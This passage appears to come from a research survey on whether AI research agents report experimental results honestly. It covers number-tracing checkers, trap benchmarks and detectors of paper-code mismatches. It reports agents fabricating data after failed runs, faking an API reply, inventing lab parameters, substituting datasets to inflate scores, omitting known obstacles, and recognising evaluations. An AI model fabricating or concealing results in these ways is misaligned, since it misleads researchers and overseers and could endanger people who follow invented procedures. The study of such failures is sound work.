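Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker also tests whether the number belongs to the result that the paper describes. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model. It searches machine-written files such as data tables and logs, but not the agent's code, notes or paper. An early version treated text extracted from the finished paper as evidence, so it could have counted a number as supported just because it appeared in the paper. The team fixed this before drawing the held-out sample.

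The checker first looks for entries that round to the reported number:

|entry − reported number| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

Here d is the number of decimal places the paper reports. For percentages, the checker also multiplies the entry by 100, so 0.0804 matches 8.04%. It then ignores matches from large blocks of raw data, which are unlikely to be the source of a summary result.

Next, it compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to each matching entry. For a number in a sentence, it uses the nearby text. For one in a table, it uses the row label, column heading and caption. An entry's labels include its field name and file path. The score is:

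score = shared words ÷ (√(all distinct words in either context) × √(words in the paper's context))

Suppose the paper's context has nine distinct words and the entry has four, all of which appear in the paper. The score is 4 ÷ (3 × 3), or about 0.44. If a long caption raised the paper's context to 36 words, the score would fall to 4 ÷ (6 × 6), or about 0.11. The checker keeps the best score among the matching entries and requires it to be at least 0.12.

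Files often contain many similar results with similar labels, so a wrong number can also get a good score. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are values slightly above and below the reported one. They differ from it by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place. It then calculates a p-value from the reported number's rank among them:

p = (1 + decoys that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + total decoys)

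The checker certifies a number only if p is at most 0.1. With ten decoys, a number that beats them all gets p = 1/11, or about 0.091. If one decoy ties with it, p rises to 2/11, or about 0.18, and the checker does not certify the number.

The added ones in the formula allow for the small number of comparisons. A reported number with no special connection to the files would be equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking, so it would come first one time in 11. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that leaving out the added ones makes p too small. A number that ranked above all ten decoys would then get p = 0, even though ten comparisons cannot rule out chance entirely.

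The result applies to randomly generated comparisons, but the checker's decoys lie at fixed distances, so the checker's p-value is better understood as a ranking rule than as an exact probability.

The two tests protect against different errors. The wording test alone accepted 18.9% of the deliberately wrong values, the decoy test alone accepted 3.8%, and the two together accepted 1.3%. But on the hand-labelled numbers, adding the decoy test to the wording test did not improve precision, and the checker found fewer traceable numbers. Most of the errors there were real values with the wrong description, which the wording test is better at catching.

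The checker has to infer a number's source from shared words because the papers do not record it. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose that systems store each claim with a link to its evidence and, where possible, the exact value used. A simple comparison could then show, for example, that a claimed improvement of 4.2 percentage points disagrees with the experiment log. The paper specifies the records this check would need but does not test the check on real papers.

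### One number certified and one refused

One paper reports that a quantum system's "half-chain entropy" rises to 0.8749 bits. Because the number is given to four decimal places, an entry in the result files matches if it differs by at most 0.00005. One file contains 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which differs by 0.00003 and so matches. The entry's wording score is 0.38.

The ten decoys range from 0.8739 to 0.8759. None scores as high as the reported number, 0.8749, so p = 1/11. Both tests pass, and the checker certifies the number. The annotator also labelled it traceable.

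Another paper reports a result of 0.1000 for an encoder that works directly on raw sensor data. The value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, so a simple search would accept it. But the best-matching entry is a training configuration setting, and its wording score of 0.11 is just below the threshold. The checker therefore does not certify the number, regardless of how the decoys score. The annotator labelled the number wrong-source.

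The refusal in the second case was correct, but the margin was small. One more shared word could have raised the score above the 0.12 threshold, and then only the decoy test could have prevented a mistaken certification.

### What certification does and does not establish

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled claims. The annotators had labelled 78 of those 85 as traceable, so the checker's precision was 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). In the held-out sample, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed the thresholds before labelling began, so they did not tune them to these labels.

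Certification shows only that a number matches a recorded result. The experiment behind it could still have a bug or use the wrong data.

The checker also misses most traceable numbers. After weighting, its recall was 34% in the held-out sample and 39% in the half of the first round reserved for testing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that it missed. In 13, it found the right entry, but the wording score was slightly too low, often because the sentence reported several numbers. In six, nearby decoys matched equally well. In the other 18, a different entry, most often a log line or one with a vague label, scored higher than the right one.

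Treating every number the checker does not certify as false would therefore be wrong more often than right. In the held-out sample, 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers were traceable (57% after weighting). In the first round, the weighted figure was 72%.

Audits that re-run code face a similar problem, and Shen and colleagues use a separate label, "blocked", for results that their tool cannot test properly. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but their tool got 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so the tool could run only the evaluation step. Because the tool ran an incomplete version of the procedure, its lower score did not contradict the report.

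### A language model given the same evidence

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to label the numbers. For each number, the model received the written labelling guide, the paper's context and the three best-matching entries, but had no access to other files. The table compares the model with the checker on the 129 claims that the team had not used to tune any method, of which 94 were traceable.

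| Method | Accepted | Of these, traceable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Both accept | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

The checker's recall is higher here than its usual one third because the recall figures are unweighted. The language model found nearly all the traceable numbers without losing precision, so it was more useful than the checker on this sample.

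It was weak at catching misattributed numbers. Across all 211 claims, it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers as traceable, but correctly rejected all six absent ones. The checker, by comparison, accepted only seven of the 53 unsupported numbers.

The language model's precision also depends on the share of numbers that are traceable, which was about three-quarters among the labelled claims. If only half the numbers in a paper were traceable and the model's error rates stayed the same, more than a quarter of the numbers it accepted would be untraceable.

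The two methods were most reliable when combined. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable, compared with 40 of the 50 that only the language model accepted. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest using the checker for certification and the language model to sort the remaining numbers for human review. However, the language model's judgments are not independent of the checker, because the checker's search selects the entries given to the model.

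### Large differences between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on the whole benchmark and obtained results for 99 of the 135 papers. Those 99 contained 14,577 numbers. Of the other 36, three contained no suitable numbers, and most of the rest had files that were too large or took too long to process.

The table's last column shows the share of the official judge's number-tracing criteria that each agent failed across all 15 of its papers.

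| Agent | Papers checked | Numbers | Certified | In no result file | Tracing criteria failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 4 | 113 | 76% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7 | 729 | 63% | 1% | 8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 15 | 1,950 | 17% | 6% | 58% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 1,746 | 17% | 5% | 39% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 8 | 1,206 | 14% | 1% | 14% |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 14 | 3,301 | 12% | 5% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 1,820 | 9% | 7% | 53% |
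| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 15 | 1,563 | 8% | 4% | 53% |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 12 | 2,149 | 8% | 3% | 56% |

The two OpenAI agents do far better than the others. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, not to how easily the checker can read their files. In the hand-labelled sample, the checker found 50% of GPT-5.6-Sol's traceable numbers and 49% of those from all the other agents combined.

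That comparison is weaker than it looks because the sampling makes the two recall figures more alike than they would be across whole papers. Certified numbers made up about 40% of the first-round sample by design, and the held-out sample was designed similarly.

Recall also seems to differ between agents. The checker certified 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers. If 92% of those certifications are correct, the checker must have found at least 70% of the agent's traceable numbers, about twice the checker's average recall. Some of OpenAI's lead may therefore come from clearer file labels or simpler sentences. For the same reason, the 92% of Claude-Fable-5's numbers that the checker did not certify are not necessarily all unsupported.

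The judge rated Claude-Opus-5.5 almost as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol, but the checker certified only 14% of Claude-Opus-5.5's numbers. Since the judge looked mainly at headline results, Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the agent reports those correctly while many of its less prominent numbers are hard to trace. Almost all of its numbers appear somewhere in its files, but most wrong numbers would too.

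Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the agent's uncertified numbers by hand. Some were traceable but appeared in sentences with many other figures, and others were values the agent had calculated while writing that were not in any file. The low rate could therefore reflect poor reporting, the checker's limits or both. They treat their explanation as a hypothesis, and testing it would require a larger labelled sample of this agent's papers.

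## What systems write when a run fails or the data are missing

To measure how often systems make up results after a failure, a researcher has to know that no real result exists. The surest way is to cause the failure deliberately, for example by giving the system an empty data file, and then read what it writes.

### The observation that prompted the tests

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) first found the problem in a broader study, *MLR-Bench*. They collected 201 research tasks from workshops at machine learning conferences to see how well AI agents could carry them out. They ran experiments for only ten of the tasks, most of them about trustworthy AI, using Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the coding agent.

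The abstract's 80% rate of "fabricated or invalidated" results comes from eight of those ten tasks. In each of the eight, an LLM judge with access to the code and logs found that the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. The rate therefore excludes numbers copied from the wrong place, and it counts synthetic or placeholder results even if the paper disclosed them. With only ten tasks, the true rate for similar ones could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. FabScore later contradicted about half the claims in a larger set of papers written by MLR-Agent, the same study's system.

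Chen and colleagues tested their judge against ten human experts. Its scores differed from the experts' by about as much as the experts' differed from one another. But the test compared ratings for qualities such as clarity and soundness, so it doesn't show how reliably the judge recognises placeholder data. The experts caught some cases from the text alone. One pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, while the paper gave 0.65.

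In one case, Chen and colleagues used the logs to trace bad results to a coding agent that had failed to run the experiment and had generated simulated results instead. A human reviewer had objected to unrealistic R² scores, which measure how well a model fits its data, and the judge had found a problem in the code. They report that this often happened after a runtime error or an unresolved software dependency, even when the agent had been explicitly told not to fabricate results. They suspect that the agent has learned to favour output that looks complete, but the logs alone can't confirm this because nobody varied the conditions to see what made the agent stop fabricating.

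### Tasks with no honest way to finish

In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) built a controlled test of this behaviour. They defined 11 kinds of trap and wrote three scenarios for each, in different fields. For each trap, they looked for the smallest defect that would make honest completion impossible and placed it in an otherwise plausible task without mentioning it. They also wrote a hidden checklist of what would count as misconduct.

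In one scenario, the agent must analyse vibration and temperature readings from industrial machines and recommend maintenance priorities, but the data file has nine column headings and no rows. In another, it must use a particular Claude model through Anthropic's API to analyse interview excerpts, but it has no API key.

The agent was a language model in a simple loop, with tools for running code and handling files and a limit of 100 steps. It could end a run by declaring the task done, which the software accepted only if a report existed, or by quitting with a reason. The intended response to a trap was to quit and explain, but that meant disobeying the system prompt, which prohibited "stopping or giving up due to errors, missing data, or uncertainty". The tool description also called quitting a "project failure".

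Yang and colleagues ran each scenario once with each of seven models, for 231 runs in total. They labelled the runs by hand from the reports and traces, using "Fail" for explicit misconduct and "Flawed" for unsound or incomplete work without misconduct. They labelled 36 runs (15.6%) as Fail. Their headline rate of 34.2% also counts the Flawed runs, which outnumbered the Fail runs, and it can include runs that openly disclosed a problem.

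| What the trap tests | Runs | Fail | Fail or Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a required tool or procedure | 21 | 7 | 20 |
| Missing data | 21 | 7 | 17 |
| Missing steps in source notes | 21 | 5 | 13 |
| Causal claims from correlations | 21 | 4 | 11 |
| Anomalies, thin evidence and conflicting records (three traps) | 63 | 11 | 16 |
| Following an exact specification | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Choosing representative benchmarks | 21 | 1 | 1 |
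| Test-set peeking and selective metrics (two traps) | 42 | 0 | 0 |

Claude 4.6 Sonnet had one Fail in 33 scenarios, GPT-5.2 had two and DeepSeek V3.2 had three. Gemini 3.1 Pro had five, Qwen3.5 had six, GLM 5 Pro had seven and Kimi 2.5 Pro had 12. With one run per scenario, small differences between models mean little, but Kimi's total is well above the others.

Yang and colleagues explain the low rates at the bottom of the table by saying that models have learned the standard rules of data science, such as not looking at the test set, but have not learned to stop when evidence is missing. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that several of the tasks in those rows can be completed honestly, so an agent that can do the work has no reason to fake it. One specification-following task, for example, supplies a formula for soil-moisture readings, the readings themselves and worked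 cases to check the code against. The claim that honest completion is impossible fits the missing-data and missing-tool traps much better.

In one run with the empty sensor file, Claude reported loading 2,400 rows. It gave an average vibration of 3.50 mm/s and a bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that appear nowhere in the data, compared the readings with an international standard and wrote a maintenance schedule. Claude didn't mention in the report that the data were synthetic, and the script that generated them was named and structured like ordinary data preparation.

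In the interview task, Qwen wrote a fake reply from the service, with a message identifier and usage statistics, and based its analysis on it. The saved file would have looked to an auditor like proof of a real call. Kimi was asked to turn incomplete laboratory notes into a procedure for making copper nanoparticles, in which a wrong detail could injure someone. It filled marked gaps in the notes with a centrifuge speed of 4,000 revolutions per minute and a solvent, and attributed both to a "literature correlation" step.

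The researchers assigned the labels themselves and did not measure how often two people would agree on them. They also tried using language models as judges, guided by the checklists, but accuracy stayed below 85%.

### What changed without the pressure to finish

Yang and colleagues then ran every model on each of the three missing-data scenarios three times with the original prompt, and three times with a version that left out the instructions against stopping, asking questions or reporting failure. The table shows the number of runs, out of 21 per scenario, in which the agent generated synthetic data and the number in which it did so without disclosing it. The counts by scenario are totals of the individual runs they list.

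| Scenario | With pressure: synthetic | Undisclosed | Without pressure: synthetic | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file of machine readings | 18 | 10 | 16 | 2 |
| Annual forecast from a week of electricity data | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ocean profiles with key measurements missing | 18 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| All (of 63) | 36 | 13 | 35 | 2 |

Removing the pressure hardly affected how often agents made up data, but undisclosed cases fell from 20.6% of runs to 3.2%. The runs are not independent, because each model repeated each scenario. A more cautious measure is the number of model and scenario combinations with at least one undisclosed case, which was seven of 21 with pressure and two without it. The effect still looks real, but most of the evidence for it comes from a single empty file.

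According to the abstract, all seven models generated synthetic data in the missing-data scenarios. But GPT-5.2 generated none in any of its 18 repeated runs. The other six models did so every time in the empty-file and ocean scenarios under pressure. So the behaviour is common among these models, but a model can evidently avoid it, even with a prompt that forbids giving up.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models have an intrinsic bias towards completing tasks. That may be right, but the second prompt still pressured the agent by requiring a comprehensive report with results and making figures mandatory. An agent with an empty file can't draw a figure of its data without making some up. In a better test of an intrinsic bias, the prompt would state that a short note explaining why the analysis is impossible counts as a finished task.

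Disclosing a limitation doesn't always fix the report either. Some agents mentioned a limitation in a separate section but left the tables and recommendations unchanged, so a manager who read only the maintenance schedule would not learn about it.

### Substitutes for data that were available

Systems also replace data when none are missing. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* while testing whether Agent Laboratory and the second AI Scientist use test data during training.

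They invented a task so that no model could have seen it before. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted or rejected. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The supplied dataset had 20,000 examples for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, and the prompt included a script for loading it.

Luo and colleagues then flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random without telling the systems, either in the validation and test sets only or in the training set as well. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would disagree with every flipped label, so it would score about 80% or 70% on the test set. The prompt gave this ceiling as the best known result. A much higher score would show that the system had seen the test labels or had used other data. Each system did five runs in each of the four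 conditions.

Neither system trained on the test data, but the second AI Scientist subsampled the dataset or made a new one in five of its 20 runs. Four of those runs reported test scores between 97.5% and 100%, where the ceiling was 70% or 80%, so a reader would think the method had beaten the best known result by around 20 or 30 points. The papers sometimes did not disclose the change of data.

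Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. In one run, it evaluated its method on part of the supplied data and reported 71%, just above the 70% ceiling. Chance could easily produce a one-point excess on a small enough subset. In the other run, it created a synthetic dataset and scored only 66%. Counting only scores above the ceiling would have missed this second run, which was identified from the code and logs.

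Nothing had blocked these runs. According to its log, Agent Laboratory used a synthetic dataset for faster training or prototyping, which is reasonable during development. The fault was keeping the synthetic data for the final result and describing the experiment as if it had used the real data. Luo and colleagues attribute the same pattern in the AI Scientist to internal feedback that rewards quick, high-scoring solutions, but they did not test this by changing the feedback.

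The hand-off between stages may also contribute. The AI Scientist writes a file describing its idea before it runs anything, and some of these files omitted the choice of dataset although the system had been prompted to include it. Luo and colleagues note that in such cases the system occasionally made up a dataset, even though suitable ones were available. The coding stage had to supply the missing detail, much as AutoResearchClaw's writing stage does when it has to describe a program it has no access to.

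### Obstacles left out of reports

All these tests used models from 2026 or earlier that newer ones have since overtaken. More capable models are not consistently better at reporting that something blocked their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests both new models failed to mention such obstacles, for example a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. On most other alignment tests they did about as well as the older model. GPT-6 Astra had by far the best integrity results in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, so the decline is from a relatively good baseline.

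The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the card's main points that the models were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Failing to notice an obstacle, such as a missing file, would be a different problem.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Changing the prompt also greatly increased disclosure in SciIntegrity-Bench. OpenAI's finding covers reports on an agent's work in general, so it does not give a rate for research papers. A paper can also omit an obstacle without reporting a false number. For example, if an agent skips an analysis because a file is missing and does not mention it, the paper is incomplete, but every number in it can still be correct.

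### Why this differs from a copying error

A faulty hand-off between stages can't explain the 2,400 rows, because the empty sensor file contained no numbers to miscopy and the same agent did the analysis and wrote the report. A bug is also unlikely, since six models independently did the same thing.

The traps produced both of the remaining behaviors, invented text and substitution. Kimi seems to have invented a plausible centrifuge speed where the notes had a gap. Claude's vibration figures are placeholder data, because the agent wrote a program to generate readings and then reported them.

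Substitution recurred when the same obstacle returned, as expected. Under pressure, each model made the same choice about whether to synthesise data in all three runs of each scenario. Yang and colleagues had set the models' randomness to its minimum, which slightly weakens this evidence.

Disclosure was much less consistent. Of the 18 pressured runs that filled the empty file with synthetic data, eight disclosed it, and each of the six models did so in some runs but not in others. The agents probably knew that the file had no data, since they wrote code to generate values for nine named columns. But if they had a settled plan to deceive, they would presumably have concealed the synthetic data more consistently. These models seem to make up data readily, and whether the final report mentions it seems to depend on small things, including the wording of the prompt.

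In a system with several stages, a later stage can repeat simulated results that an earlier stage substituted for real ones. MLR-Agent used Claude Code for the experiments and could use another model to write the paper from a report, figures and a log of commands. If the coding agent's report presents simulated results as real, the writing model may describe them accurately and still produce a false paper.

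The tests also suggest why agents so often fabricate results even when told not to. In MLR-Bench, as in the early AI Scientist and Jr. AI Scientist, the system still had to deliver a complete paper. Without real results, an agent has to break either that requirement or the ban on fabrication. In SciIntegrity-Bench, agents were more honest about the data when they were no longer forbidden to give up, even though no new rule against fabrication was added.

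### How far a planted trap resembles ordinary research

A trap measures what happens after an agent meets an obstacle, but it can't show how often agents meet one. The share of papers with hidden substitutes is roughly:

share of projects that hit such an obstacle × share of those that substitute × share of substitutes left undisclosed

In the empty-file and ocean scenarios under pressure, agents made substitutions in 36 of 42 runs and hid them in 13, or 31% of the total. At that rate, about 1.5% of papers would contain a hidden substitution if one project in 20 met a comparable obstacle, and about 10% would if one in three did. These figures are only illustrations, because the models and obstacles in practice would differ from those in the test.

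The first AI Scientist often ran into obstacles in Beel and colleagues' test, but when an experiment failed, it wrote no paper about it. The SciIntegrity-Bench prompt was meant to keep systems from taking that option. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, which supplied working code and real data, agents were far more likely to cut required work than to make up a dataset. This suggests that wholesale invention is much rarer when agents start with sound materials.

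The forecasting scenario is consistent with this. It provided a week of real electricity readings, too little for an annual forecast but enough for a limited analysis, and no agent generated synthetic data under pressure. But the ocean scenario also contained some real information, and six models made up data there every time. The difference may be whether the missing part is essential to what the user asked for, though three scenarios are too few to tell.

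The traps are realistic in other ways. Yang and colleagues adapted their prompt, including the demand to finish, from an existing benchmark for research agents. A fully automated research system also has nobody to ask when a file is empty. Luo and colleagues found seven altered datasets in 40 runs. These cases may be closer to everyday work because the two systems tested had all the data they needed, but both relied on models that are now old.

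If the newest models do well on these tests, that may be only weak evidence of what they write when a real experiment fails. An empty file with a neat header could look like a demonstration or a test, and an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. Mowshowitz lists among the system card's main points that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor.

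## How many known mismatches the detectors find

Calculating a detector's recall requires a list of the mismatches it should have found. Chen and colleagues had no such list for FabScore, so they could report only its precision. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured their checker's recall for correct numbers, but not for faults.

Other researchers have collected mismatches that readers had reported, planted new ones, or had people check every result in a small sample.

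### Faults that readers had already reported

The newest version of SciCoQA, a dataset by Baumgärtner and Gurevych, contains 635 disagreements between papers and their code, 92 real and 543 synthetic. The real ones come from GitHub issues, where users report problems with published code, and from papers reporting attempts to reproduce other researchers' work. A small language model narrowed 10,636 issues to 232, and manual filtering left 59. Another 65 cases came from 171 reproduction papers. After a final round of checks, 92 cases from 72 papers remained.

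For the synthetic cases, GPT-5 edited the code of 204 papers so that it no longer matched the text. On average, each edit removed about three lines and added about two.

A disagreement between paper and code counts as a discrepancy only if it changes the scientific logic, the experimental protocol or the mathematics. The code may do something different from what the paper describes, or it may lack a described step. It may also contain an important component that the paper never mentions, which the dataset calls a paper omission. Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude bugs, routine engineering such as adding a tiny number to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and default settings that differ from the paper's if users can change them without editing the code.

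A bug can be hard to distinguish from a discrepancy. In one real case, the code penalizes positive values when it should penalize negative ones. This looks like a slip, but it counts as a discrepancy because the code contradicts a formula in the paper. SciCoQA's rule for what counts is stricter than the Google audit's stated rule but more lenient than the rules in Lee and colleagues' benchmark.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave each paper and its code to 22 models and asked them to list the discrepancies. Another model judged whether anything on each list matched the known discrepancy. The table shows the recall of three of the strongest models. Its last three columns combine real and synthetic cases.

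| Model | Real | Synthetic | Code differs from paper | Step missing from code | Component missing from paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 70.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 64.3% | 63.8% | 70.1% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 62.7% | 41.9% |

The best detector found 43 of the 92 real cases, a recall of 46.7%. GPT-5's 70.0% recall on synthetic cases overstates its ability because GPT-5 wrote those edits, but the other two models also did better on synthetic cases than on real ones. A test with only synthetic cases would therefore have made these detectors look better than they are.

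Paper omissions, where the code does something the paper doesn't mention, are the hardest to find. A detector can look in the code for each step the paper describes, but it can't treat every detail missing from the paper as a discrepancy, because most code contains many details that no paper needs to mention. Long inputs also make discrepancies harder to find. GPT-5 found 77.5% of them when the relevant code came within the first 32,000 tokens of the prompt, but 50.7% when it came after 131,000.

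Most models did worst on the newest papers, perhaps because the older ones were in their training data. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych removed the paper from the prompt, the eight best models still found an average of 20.8% of the real discrepancies, about half their usual rate. The repositories' documentation probably contained some of the clues, but the models may also have memorised the papers. A paper that an automated system has just written can't be in the training data, so models could find a smaller share of its discrepancies. On the other hand, a hard-coded score under a comment about mock data should be easier to spot than an unmentioned normalisation layer.

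The list of known discrepancies is incomplete. For 20 of the papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked by hand the extra discrepancies that three models had reported. Adding the valid ones to those already in the dataset gave 129 discrepancies, or more than six per paper. GPT-5 had found 51% of these and Gemini 2.5 Pro 41%. These figures are probably too high, because much of the list came from the models being tested, and it leaves out any discrepancy that both the models and the human readers missed.

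### Searching from the code as well as the paper

A detector that starts from the paper's claims can check whether each has matching code, but it can miss code that the paper never mentions. The tool in *Dude* therefore searches in both directions. One agent extracts claims from the paper and another looks for the code behind them. Then an agent picks out notable behaviour in the code that those claims don't cover, and another looks for it in the paper.

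Searching from the paper to the code and from the code to the paper is not enough, because it produces many false alarms. An agent that starts from a general statement in the paper may guess how the code should implement it, then report a mismatch when the code does something equally valid. An agent that starts from the code may report trivial details.

The tool has the agents negotiate for up to two rounds to deal with wrong guesses. A paper agent looks for objections that go beyond the text and makes the claim's description more precise, and a code agent then checks the claim again. The tool also filters out code that is trivial for the paper being checked. For example, code that stores numbers at low precision matters in a paper on compressing models but not in one on a new way to classify data.

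*Dude* reports these results on SciCoQA's 92 real cases:

| Method | Recall, GPT-5.4 | Precision, GPT-5.4 | Recall, DeepSeek V4 | Precision, DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, single pass | 58.7% | 91.5% | 52.2% | 84.2% |
| Several agents, both directions | 75.0% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 76.4% |
| The full tool | 80.4% | 93.7% | 75.0% | 93.2% |

With GPT-5.4, the full tool found 74 of the 92 cases, 20 more than a single pass found, and used 7% more tokens. Across four models, the average gain was largest for paper omissions, at 28.5 percentage points.

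The 80.4% may be slightly too high. The issues and reproduction reports behind SciCoQA are public, so a recent model may have seen them in training, and one of the tool's agents can search the web. But the tool also did well on 20 recent conference papers with no published list of faults. It found 45 valid discrepancies, compared with 29 for a single pass, and each method raised three false alarms. Nobody knows how many discrepancies those papers contain, so this second test can't measure recall.

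Judging by these results, FabScore and the Google audit's method check probably missed much of what the code did but the AI-written papers left out, because both checks start from the paper.

### The same projects with and without the record

All these detectors could read the code. Luo and colleagues tested how much worse a judge does without it, using projects by Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 cases, half with the fault and half without. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code added.

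| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the judge found 47.0% of the faults and wrongly flagged 44.3% of the sound projects. This is little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. When the judge also had the logs and code, it found 78.3% of the faults and wrongly flagged 30.0% of the sound projects.

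The experiment's design explains part of the gap. Neither system had trained on test data in the earlier experiments, so Luo and colleagues created such cases by editing the code and logs. If the paper's text stayed the same, a judge who saw only the paper could not have detected them. Also, not all of the four faults are mismatches, since a paper can accurately describe an unsuitable benchmark. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of the record than for how many mismatches a judge would find.

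False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If one project in ten had a fault, a judge with these error rates would flag about 35 of every 100 projects, and only about eight of those 35 would be faulty.

### When people check every result

In *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), coding agents re-ran experiments from published papers and reported new measurements. Two auditing agents then looked for results that the coding agents had not properly measured, such as copied values. To measure the auditors' recall without collecting or planting faults, two people checked all 818 results from eight randomly chosen papers, including those that neither auditor had flagged.

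An auditor using GPT-5.6 Sol caught 31 of the 39 results found to be invalid (79.5%), and one using Claude Opus 5 caught 24 (61.5%). Each wrongly flagged four of the 779 valid results.

One of the invalid results shows why an auditor needs more than the final files. A round of training took 32.5 seconds, but the coding agent reported 206 seconds, which was a projection for the full dataset. The agent also changed the result files after the program had finished, so the report matched the files but not the program's original output.

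Both auditors probably had higher recall than Claude Code did in FabScore, where a rough calculation put it at 53% or less. Their task was easier because the coding agents had to document each run in detail. The 39 invalid results are also not independent, since several can come from the same run.

### Why there is no human base rate

People wrote the papers behind SciCoQA's real cases, so method-code mismatches are not unique to AI-written papers. One paper defines a model's confidence in a question as the share of its sampled answers that are correct. Its code takes the maximum instead of the average, so a single correct answer gives full confidence. The code also calculates the average but doesn't use it for this purpose. The made-up example in the first section has the same mistake, a maximum labelled as a mean.

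Another paper describes a shared training process in which each worker takes several steps and adds up the results. In the code, each worker stops after one step, and the lines that would add up the results are commented out. Baumgärtner and Gurevych point out that such discrepancies often have innocent causes. Someone may update the code after the paper is finished or simplify the text to make it readable, or different people may write the paper and the code.

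These cases can't show how common mismatches are, because each one entered the dataset only after somebody noticed something wrong. The GitHub search covered 1,890 repositories, but a repository may have no relevant complaint because nobody compared it with the paper. Dividing the number of known cases by the number of repositories would mostly measure how often people check and report what they find.

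*Position* (2026), a paper on making research easier to verify, calls differences between papers and code "not uncommon" but gives no rate in its discussion of them. Three other studies give figures for published papers that were not selected for being faulty.

Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring a base rate of mismatches. They drew 50 papers at random from the ICML 2026 "Spotlight" papers that had code and experiments, and kept the 36 they could test. Of 1,463 results in the main tables, 12.5% did not match the published number when people re-ran the experiment, and another 12.7% could not be run because of missing files or faulty code. A separate agent-assisted analysis recorded 238 contradictions between papers and code, but this is not a human-validated error rate. In one of these contradictions, the learning rate was ten times higher in the code than in the paper. SciCoQA would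 not count that as a mismatch if a user could change the setting.

*Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) found 20 disagreements between the published numbers and the supplied code or data in 13 of 23 software engineering papers (57%). All 13 had earned a badge for reusable research materials. The most common cause was that the public materials differed from those used for the paper. Five disagreements were copying errors and four were rounding errors. The sample consisted of recent papers whose materials were well packaged and gave the same output every time, so it doesn't represent the field.

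*Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier on 44 bioinformatics projects and found no matching code for an average of 22.4% of the sentences about methods. The classifier agreed with human checkers about 79% of the time. In the cases that people confirmed, the code was usually missing because the authors had not considered it essential enough to release. FabScore would call such claims unverifiable, not contradicted.

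The 22.4% is therefore not comparable with the 21.2% of claims that FabScore contradicted. The 57% of papers with a wrong number is also hard to compare with the AI audits, because a single rounding error was enough for a paper to count. Some of the 2026 papers probably used coding agents too, so even an accurate rate for them would not describe purely human work. A fair comparison would apply one detector, with one set of rules, to AI-written and human-written papers of the same kind, and have people check a sample of the claims it did not flag.

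## Whether giving the writing stage the experimental record removes the mismatches

If a paper misreports an experiment because the writing model never saw the relevant log or code, giving the model that material should prevent the error. Several developers have tried this, usually together with checks on the finished draft. If the model makes fewer errors with this material, it probably lacked information before. A filter that deletes unsupported numbers from the draft, however, works equally well on invented and miscopied numbers, so its success doesn't show why the errors occurred.

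### Ready-made tables and methods written from code

The writing agent in Jr. AI Scientist receives the code of the final method and a summary file for each stage of the experiments. For the ablations, the system also converts the result files into finished tables. Miyai and colleagues report that the conversion greatly reduced errors in copying numbers. The summary files already contained the same results, so the errors it removed were probably slips in transcription rather than gaps in what the agent was given.

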